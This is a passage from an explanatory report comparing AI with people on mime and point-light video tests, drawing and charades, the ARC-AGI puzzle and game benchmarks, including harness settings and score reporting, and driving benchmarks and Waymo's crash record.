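*MIMEQA*, by Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, used longer performances. The researchers collected 101 mime videos from YouTube, nearly eight hours in total, and wrote 806 questions about them. Some questions asked what imaginary object a performer was holding. Others asked why a character did something, or how the characters' relationship changed during the story.

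People answered 86.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 38.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.3 percent for GPT-4o. Gemini scored 15.5 percent when given only the questions, because the wording sometimes gave the answer away, so the videos added about 23 percentage points to its score.

Questions about identifying imaginary objects and activities were the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 28.4 percent of them correctly, compared with 89.8 percent for people. It answered 54.7 percent of the questions about what characters believed or wanted correctly, but it could answer 32 percent of those without seeing the video.

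A model that made a mistake about an object could then get the rest of the story wrong. When asked what happened after a man raised his hands, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that he swung from a trapeze. When the question mentioned that he had lifted two children, the model correctly answered that he juggled them. In another video, surgeons used their phones during an operation and left one inside the patient. When asked how their actions reflected their professionalism, the model praised them for performing surgery and mourning the patient. It seems to have relied on what surgeons usually do, or on the wording of the question, instead of what happened in the video.

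Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better on videos that contained meaningful text, such as a sign naming the subject, scoring 44.8 percent on these and 31.8 percent on the rest. Li and colleagues further trained a large open model on 80 percent of the questions. Its overall score on the remainder rose from 22.5 to 26.6 percent, but its score on imaginary objects and activities stayed at 7.1 percent.

An even sparser test shows only moving dots at the body's joints. People can usually recognise walking, dancing or climbing from such dots. *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 228 of these clips, asking them to choose the action from three options. On clips of one person, GPT-5 was right 40.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.1 percent. Guessing would give 33.3 percent, and people scored about 93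 percent.

This gap is hard to interpret, partly because the human score came from only two people. The models received eight small consecutive frames from each clip, which at 30 frames per second would cover about a quarter of a second. That may be too short to distinguish climbing a ladder from washing a window. If the two people saw complete clips, they had much more information than the models. The study is good evidence that these models did poorly with a few frames of dots, but weak evidence that they could not understand movement in a longer video.

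All of these mime scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they don't establish the limits of AI in late 2026. Current models would probably score much higher, given how well the best ones did on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, though vision remained their weak point. The tests with misleading scenery could help show whether current models would still rely on the background.

Charades, a widely used video collection, contains everyday activities that online workers filmed at home, such as tidying a room or drinking from a cup. The workers used real objects and nobody had to guess a hidden word, so a high score on the collection does not show that a model can play charades. Cho and colleagues note that common collections of this kind contain no mimed actions.

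### Acting out a word

These studies cover the drawing game much better than the acting game:

| Part of the game | Drawing | Mime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising | Yu and colleagues, Mukherjee and colleagues, Clark and colleagues, Khan and Sarvadevabhatla | Cho and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Kadambi and colleagues |
| Producing for a person | Clark and colleagues, Khan and Sarvadevabhatla; from photographs, Mukherjee and colleagues | None of these studies |
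| Revising after a wrong guess | Clark and colleagues and Khan and Sarvadevabhatla, both in a limited way | None of these studies |
| Judging what a particular partner knows | None directly | None of these studies |

None of these tests asked an AI to act out a word for a person, which is their largest gap. The nearest experiment is BioMotion Arena, which Kadambi and colleagues describe briefly. Language models generated animations of body movement, and people judged which looked more natural. Making movement look natural is a different skill from communicating a word. An exaggerated tiptoe with a sack over one shoulder would be unrealistic, but it would make "burglar" much easier to guess than a natural walk would.

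None of these studies had a leading 2026 model draw for a human guesser. The weak results for AI drawing come from programs built in 2021 and 2025, and the 2025 program used an image generator from 2022. Newer generators can produce far better pictures, but that alone might not close the gap, because a beautiful picture of money would still be a poor clue for "hiring".

### A fair test of the whole game

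A fair test would have an AI play both roles with human strangers, who should not know whether their partner was a person or a program. Human pairs would play with the same words and time limits. The words should be secret until the test and should include verbs, adjectives and abstract ideas, because a short list of nouns favours programs that have memorised how people draw them. Reporting results both with and without a limit on guesses would also help, since a fast program can gain from trying more words when guesses are unlimited.

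In charades, the AI also needs a body. A robot might choose an excellent mime and still lose because its hands are clumsy. One solution would be for both sides to perform through the same animated character. People would control it with motion-capture suits, as the actors did for Cho and colleagues, and the AI would generate its movements directly.

The test would also need far more games than most of these studies used. Suppose human pairs win about 65 percent of the time and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of d. The number of games needed on each side is roughly

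$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With p at 0.65, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 360 games on each side, and a five-point difference about 1,400. More games would be needed if the same people played many of them, because their results would not be independent. The researchers should also choose their skilled players by their results in earlier games. If they pick the people who did best in the test itself, some will have been lucky, and the human score will be too high.

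Researchers could test whether the AI adapts to its partner by having the guesser make a particular mistake, since even a large number of wins would not show this. For the word "beach", one partner might say "desert" and another "holiday". A good drawer would add the sea for the first partner and remove a suitcase for the second. A program that drew the same thing both times would be ignoring the guess.

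A similar experiment could test how well the AI judges what its partner knows. Before drawing "bishop", the AI might learn that one partner plays chess and another works in a church. A chess piece would suit the first partner, and a tall pointed hat would suit the second. Researchers could then swap the drawings between partners. If each drawing worked better for the person it was made for, that would be direct evidence that the AI had used what it knew about the partners.

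## Tests on unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and related suites

AlphaZero and AlphaStar practised extensively on games their developers had chosen in advance, so their victories could reflect that practice more than an ability to learn. Testers can address this by using games that are new to the system and measuring how much play it needs to learn them. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and in 2019 he published the first of three tests based on this idea. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, made the other two, and the latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists entirely of new games.

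### Coloured grids

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, is a collection of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed outline with red, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle.

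ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest, a method that keeps training the program on each puzzle it is trying to solve reached 53.5 percent. Language models that answered immediately did badly even as developers made them much larger. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, did better, and ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that readers should revise their intuitions about what AI could do. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared three months later, language models without such extended reasoning scored 0 percent on it, according to ARC Prize (2025).

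ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now both close to saturation. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries from June to November 2026 all score 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in an open ARC-AGI-2 contest, in which programs run offline, rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026.

Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. ARC puzzles are stored as digits that each stand for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only the digits and did not name the benchmark, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. The hidden puzzles were never public, so this is a milder problem than having the answers in the training data.

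But a developer can gain nearly as much without the answers. A model writes new puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. A hidden puzzle will then closely resemble something the model has practised. ARC Prize believes this has happened with leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally". Developers had a motive, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores for their models that year.

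The colour code does not show how much such practice raised anyone's score. The team that won in 2025 trained openly on generated puzzles and reached only 24 percent, though with a small model. ARC Prize concluded that hidden puzzles need to differ in kind from the public ones, and it designed its next test that way.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on March 25, 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise contains only instructions on how to reply. Nothing in the game changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter.

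In one game, labelled cd82, one key turns a container and another pours paint from it. A pattern is shown in the top left corner. A player can learn what each key does by pressing it, but still has to guess that the aim is to copy the pattern, and then plan which way to turn the container before each pour. ARC Prize describes the abilities involved as exploring, modelling how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning.

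An in-house studio built the games under strict limits. Players need only the kind of basic knowledge Chollet proposed, plus an intuitive sense of how objects bounce and fall. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and they don't use green to mean "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has already learned. Random key presses should not beat a level more than once in 10,000 tries, though the designers allow a higher success rate on the tutorials. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

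The studio also had a practical check for novelty. It considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test models through the companies' own interfaces, and the last 55 are for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different. To show that scores on the public games prove nothing, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100 percent on them by replaying human moves.

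Semi-private games stay secret only if the company running the model does not keep them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the terms of use would have let Anthropic keep the test questions.

### Counting actions

An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. At launch, the score for each level was

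$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.01, or 1 percent. Without the squaring it would be 10 percent, which ARC Prize thought too generous for a player that had mostly been trying things at random. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and an unfinished level scores zero.

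In practice, the model in this example would score zero. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so it would stop this one at 50 actions.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries a fifteenth of the weight and the last carries a third, so a model that does perfectly on the tutorial level but completes no others scores 6.7 percent for the game. The final score is the average across all games.

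The weak point of the original rule was its baseline, which came from the second-best of about ten first-time players. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 16, 20 and 30 actions. The baseline is then 10, so an AI that takes 16 actions scores (10 ÷ 16)², or 39 percent. It would look far below human level even though it used as many actions as the median person who finished.

In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the baseline would be the median among players who completed the level, which raises the AI's score in this example to 100 percent. ARC Prize said it made the change because luck could affect the old baseline. On at least one level, players could not tell at the start which route was shorter, so one person's lucky first choice set a standard that good reasoning could not reliably meet.

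ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level's score from 100 to 115 percent. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on seven levels and narrowly missed it on the eighth could not score 100 percent for the game. Now the seven good levels can make up for the bad one, although the game's total score still cannot exceed 100 percent and unfinished levels still lower it. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 percent for a level, but the paper's text gives 115. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

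### What "100 percent solvable" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the gap as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Only the 0.26 percent is a score under the rule above; the 100 percent means that at least two people had finished every game.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people made one attempt each at every game, and the studio revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people completed. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

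People completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent) in the records that ARC Prize published for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. All ten players completed the easiest game, but only two of 14 completed bp35. The public games are also the easier ones in the benchmark. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48 percent. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 percent, which is inconsistent with these figures.

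The testers would surely have finished more games with more time. Half of the failed attempts lasted under six minutes, and because testers were paid per finished game, they had a reason to abandon hard ones. Even so, an AI that scores 100 percent has done much better than an ordinary first-time player, who often doesn't reach the last level. Changing the baseline to the median did not remove this difference, because the median leaves out everyone who failed the level.

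### How models failed in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why the models scored so low. AI coding tools compared each attempt with a written solution to the game, and a person checked the findings.

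The most common failure was noticing what an action did without understanding what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan to copy the pattern.

The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. In other attempts, the models misidentified the game as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. These mistakes suggest that extensive knowledge of games can interfere with learning a new one.

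Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistaken idea of the rules. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required pushing shapes into place, and the model kept relying on the same false belief and made no progress.

Opus tended to fail by settling on one theory and acting on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but did not commit to any. This comparison is a little uncertain because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize had to study it in a separate run that prompted the model to explain itself. The test software may also have caused some of the forgetting, as OpenAI argued two months later.

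### Whether the model or the harness forgot

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 percent in July, about 18 times GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI still found this puzzlingly low for a model that had solved a long-standing mathematics problem and finished Pokémon FireRed. Its staff reviewed the attempts and attributed the low score to two features of ARC Prize's harness.

The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 frames. Some levels take a person 50 actions, so a model could no longer see the start of such a level by the time it reached the end.

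OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

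The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent with the 30.2 percent that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5 because OpenAI tested its model on the easier public games, while ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on hidden ones.

ARC Prize had good reasons to keep the harness plain. It had seen that a well-designed harness could raise a model's score a lot, and such a score partly measures the work of the people who designed the harness. A team at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of another game, tr87, but left it at 0 on bp35. The tr87 result shows that the model could read the grid and use the controls well enough, while the bp35 result shows that strategies people design for some games do not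 carry over to all of them.

OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no information about the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted this, ruling out software made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that every customer can use, provided that ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. Companies would then be using different settings, which makes comparisons between them less exact.

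ARC Prize now reports two kinds of score. One uses its standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses a provider adapter, which applies the model provider's own method of keeping reasoning and shortening the history.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
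| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results that ARC Prize published on December 4. ARC Prize's general results table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent without naming the harness. This is presumably the adapter score, since the standard score is much lower, so the table appears to mix standard and adapter scores. GPT-5.6's 7.78 percent comes from the harness that deleted the model's reasoning, which probably explains much of the 90-point gap between the two models.

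The models' ranking also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it quoted the 99.9 percent score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark's own software. Both figures were public, and quoting only the higher one was misleading. But the adapter score seems fairer for comparisons with people, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move ago. A person who forgot every thought after each key press and had only a page of notes would probably do much worse too.

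Results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* support this view. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every level of reasoning effort. On the standard harness it scored 62.7 percent at maximum effort but only 17.5 percent at low effort, which was worse than the 35.2 percent it scored with reasoning switched off. This is probably because a model with no private reasoning has to do its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard score depends heavily on how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI ought to manage under these conditions, but note-taking, though useful, is a different skill from learning a game.

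### Fewer actions than the median person

With the adapter and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model either failed to understand a game or, once it understood, played about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they began to finish the games.

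Astra's result is the strongest evidence so far that AI can succeed at games without massive practice. OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of play to master one game, while Astra needed less experience of each new game than the median person who finished the level, who was also new to the game.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. It invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how long a mechanism was and which moves remained, in lines such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test, where it could also write and run programs, it wrote one to find routes through a maze, added rules for fighting the guards, then built a model of their patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. The people tested had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so that test is better evidence of what Astra can do with tools than of how it compares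 with people.

The action count leaves out how much money was spent. At its best setting, Astra with the adapter cost about $18,800 to run on the 55 semi-private games, or $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. This price difference matters to a buyer but has little to do with how much experience Astra needed.

Chollet's measure of intelligence adjusts for both prior knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 adjusts only for experience. The studio tried to hold prior knowledge constant by leaving out language and familiar symbols, but it could not prevent a company from training a model on thousands of its own games with coloured grids and unexplained keys. The format has been public since a preview in July 2025, and such training may explain part of Opus 5's jump, as The Decoder suggested.

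Such practice would make the result less impressive but not meaningless. A model that had played 10,000 similar games would have learned to test every key and look for a pattern to match, but it would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game. Human players also have years of experience with puzzles and video games. The best evidence on how much preparation can help comes from the 2026 competition, in which teams built programs specifically for ARC-AGI-3 and ran them offline. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. A team called Fields Model finished 1.40 points behind. According to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, NVIDIA's team came third, almost 12 points behind Fields Model. A year earlier, the winner of the preview contest scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games, using a small network that predicted which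 key presses would change the screen.

So teams can get most of a high score by preparing for this kind of game. Because outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI prepared, Astra's score is weaker evidence of its general ability. A similar score on a new set of games with a different look, different controls and no advance notice would be more convincing.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It considers the result meaningful progress, but points out that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end, unlike most of what people learn to do. This position is reasonable, and ARC Prize stated it before any model had scored 1 percent, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's result.

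### New video games

Togelius and colleagues have argued that AI still cannot learn a new video game as fast as a person. This was true of the reinforcement learning programs that mastered Atari games. Even Agent57's successor, which learned much faster, played each game for the equivalent of 39 days. The low scores in *AI GameStore* suggest that the argument also holds for general-purpose models.

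Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a leading model now learns short, turn-based puzzle games faster than the typical person who completes them, if "fast" means in few actions. Whether it would also beat people at the games in *AI GameStore* is unknown. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from below 1 percent to 100 in eight months, so the older *AI GameStore* result may no longer hold. But a rebuilt phone game may depend on timing, aim and a quick reading of a busy picture, all of which ARC Prize deliberately removed from its test. Models taking ARC-AGI-3 don't need vision, because the harness gives them each frame as text.

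There is less evidence from commercial games. OpenAI cites a video in which GPT-5.6 Sol beats a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The challenge was random, so the model could not have memorised it. However, the game is a sequel, and players have written at length about the first one. The video also shows only one win, and there is no record of how many attempts a person would have needed.

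Unfamiliar games that run in real time or take many hours remain largely untested. A real-time game keeps moving while the model thinks, which would penalise a model that takes a minute over a decision, however good the decision was. People finish most ARC-AGI-3 games within minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed, which takes many hours, but that game is old and the internet is full of guides to it. A test of long play would need a new game of similar length, in which a mistake in the first hour might not show until the tenth.

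The last gap is that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether players can choose their own goals. A player has to discover the goal, but the designers have set it, and the game signals when the player reaches it. In a building game such as Minecraft, players decide what is worth making, and a scorer would have to judge whether the result was good. ARC Prize is working in this direction with ARC-AGI-4. According to Faisal, it plans to release the test in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones.

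## Driving: simulators, competitions and road crash records

Traffic, unlike an ARC-AGI-3 game, keeps moving while a driver thinks, and a mistake can kill someone. "Driving" covers several different tests. Engineers have built programs that cross a desert, win races in a video game, follow routes in a simulator and carry paying passengers through cities, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

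### The DARPA challenges

In March 2004, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million to the team with the fastest driverless vehicle to finish a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest, covering a little over seven miles before it ran off the track and got stuck on an embankment.

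In October 2005, five of 23 vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. The teams received the route as a list of GPS points two hours before the start, so a vehicle only had to find drivable ground between one point and the next. Stanley used lasers to find flat ground nearby, learned what that ground looked like in its camera images, and searched the images for similar ground further ahead. This let it drive faster than the range of its lasers would have allowed.

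The 2007 Urban Challenge added traffic. On a closed air force base in California, the vehicles had six hours to drive about 60 miles alongside each other and human-driven cars, merging, parking and waiting their turn at junctions. Six of the 11 vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. The course had no pedestrians, and the vehicles did not have to read traffic lights. DARPA set no human baseline, since an ordinary driver would have found all three courses manageable.

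### Racing in a video game

In 2021, four copies of Gran Turismo Sophy, a program by Sony AI, raced four of the world's best players of the game in two matches (Wurman et al., 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*). The human players won the first match, in July, by 86 points to 70. After more training, Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52.

Sophy had to overtake without barging into other cars, which is hard to teach because racing's rules on fair contact are vague. The researchers penalised collisions during training, but too large a penalty made the program drive timidly. Sophy was superhuman at controlling a car at its limits and at racing tactics. The game supplied a map of the track and the exact position and speed of nearby cars, so Sophy did not need vision. It also did not have to predict what people beside the track would do.

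### What simulator benchmarks score

Simulators let researchers test the parts of driving that a race leaves out, without endangering anyone. CARLA, a widely used free simulator, sends a program along routes through virtual towns. Its original scoring rule was

$$\text{driving score} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A program that never moves scores zero, even though it hits nothing. A program that completes 90 percent of a route, hits one car and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38.

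Because penalties multiply, a decent driver can score close to zero on a long route. Bench2Drive, a 2024 benchmark that runs in CARLA, therefore uses 220 short routes, each built around one situation, such as a car cutting in.

NAVSIM, also from 2024, tests driving programs on recordings of real traffic. The program plans a path for the next four seconds and receives a score that combines safety, progress and comfort. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the program does. The human drivers' recorded paths scored 94.8 out of 100, so a program could beat the human baseline by planning slightly tidier four-second paths, which would be a very weak reason to call it a superhuman driver.

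Serious mistakes are also too rare for these tests to measure. In the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, an average human driver is in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A program could drive a few hundred short routes perfectly and still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

### How to compare a driverless car with people

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest public record. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles through June 2026 without a human driver in the car, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of people as follows:

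1. Count the crashes of a given severity, whoever was at fault. A federal order requires companies to report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.
2. Divide by the miles driven.
3. Calculate the same rate for people, from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Give more weight to the districts where the driverless cars drive most.
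4. Allow for human crashes that nobody reported.
5. Calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences that the data reasonably allow.

The comparison in step 3 depends on whether human crash rates count crashes or crashed cars. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and hit each other, the rate is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed car per 100 miles. A company's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing it with the rate of human crashes would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous in this example.

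NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police. With a correction for this, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, which is 82 percent fewer. Even without the correction, the human rate is about 2.56 and Waymo's is 74 percent lower.

The confidence interval is widest for the most serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo had three. A count of three is consistent with an underlying average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

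### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, covering the first 56.7 million miles. It found 79 percent fewer injury crashes than among people, as Claims Journal (2026) notes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* adds that suspected serious injuries were 85 percent lower and intersection crashes 96 percent lower. The distance has since grown almost fivefold, and the results have held up:

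| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
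| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total of about 183. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, helps explain why. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. A careful driver has limited control over the car behind, and Waymo's cars were hit from behind only 40 percent less often than human-driven cars.

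The IIHS study is the best independent check on Waymo's own figures. The researchers read the federal reports of driverless crashes, judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared those with crashes that people did report. Since people fail to report some crashes that they should, this method probably favours the human drivers. Waymo's rate was still 68 percent lower, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81 percent. The study covers about 50 million miles, which is too few to show much about the most serious crashes.

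Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by city. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. San Francisco therefore accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in Los Angeles is 65 percent, which may be a better guide to results in a city with safer human drivers.

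The human baseline is the average of everyone on the road, including drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Vehicle age is easier to adjust for. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference. Sobriety and attention may explain much of it, although never driving drunk is a real advantage of automated cars.

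### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more often than people do. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has exactly that death rate, F, its chance of driving n miles without a death is

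$$(1 - F)^n$$

A run without deaths becomes convincing when this chance falls to 5 percent, which gives 95 percent confidence that the fleet's rate is no worse than F:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{0.0000000109} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. The same formula gives 3.9 million miles for injuries, based on the US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. This lower requirement is why Waymo's record is already convincing on injuries.

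Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of 275 million at the end of June 2026 and drives millions of miles a week, so it presumably got there in July. But the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit several vehicles at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo did nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes blameless drivers, so a fair count has to include this crash. Each death raises the distance required:

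| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

At the national rate for human drivers, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, but does not list deaths separately. Even if there was only one death, a fleet of average human drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time. The national rate is also a poor match because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths.

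Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show that its death rate is 20 percent lower than the human one. They assumed that the fleet doesn't change, but Waymo keeps updating its software, so some of its miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The steep fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too, because both mostly come from the same kinds of crash.

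### School buses, roadworks and floods

Most of the official action against Waymo concerns behaviour that did not cause a crash. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software because they had driven past school buses stopped with red lights flashing. CarComplaints' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed the cars to keep out of the way of buses. After a car had correctly stopped, its software could classify it as blocking the school bus and make it drive on.

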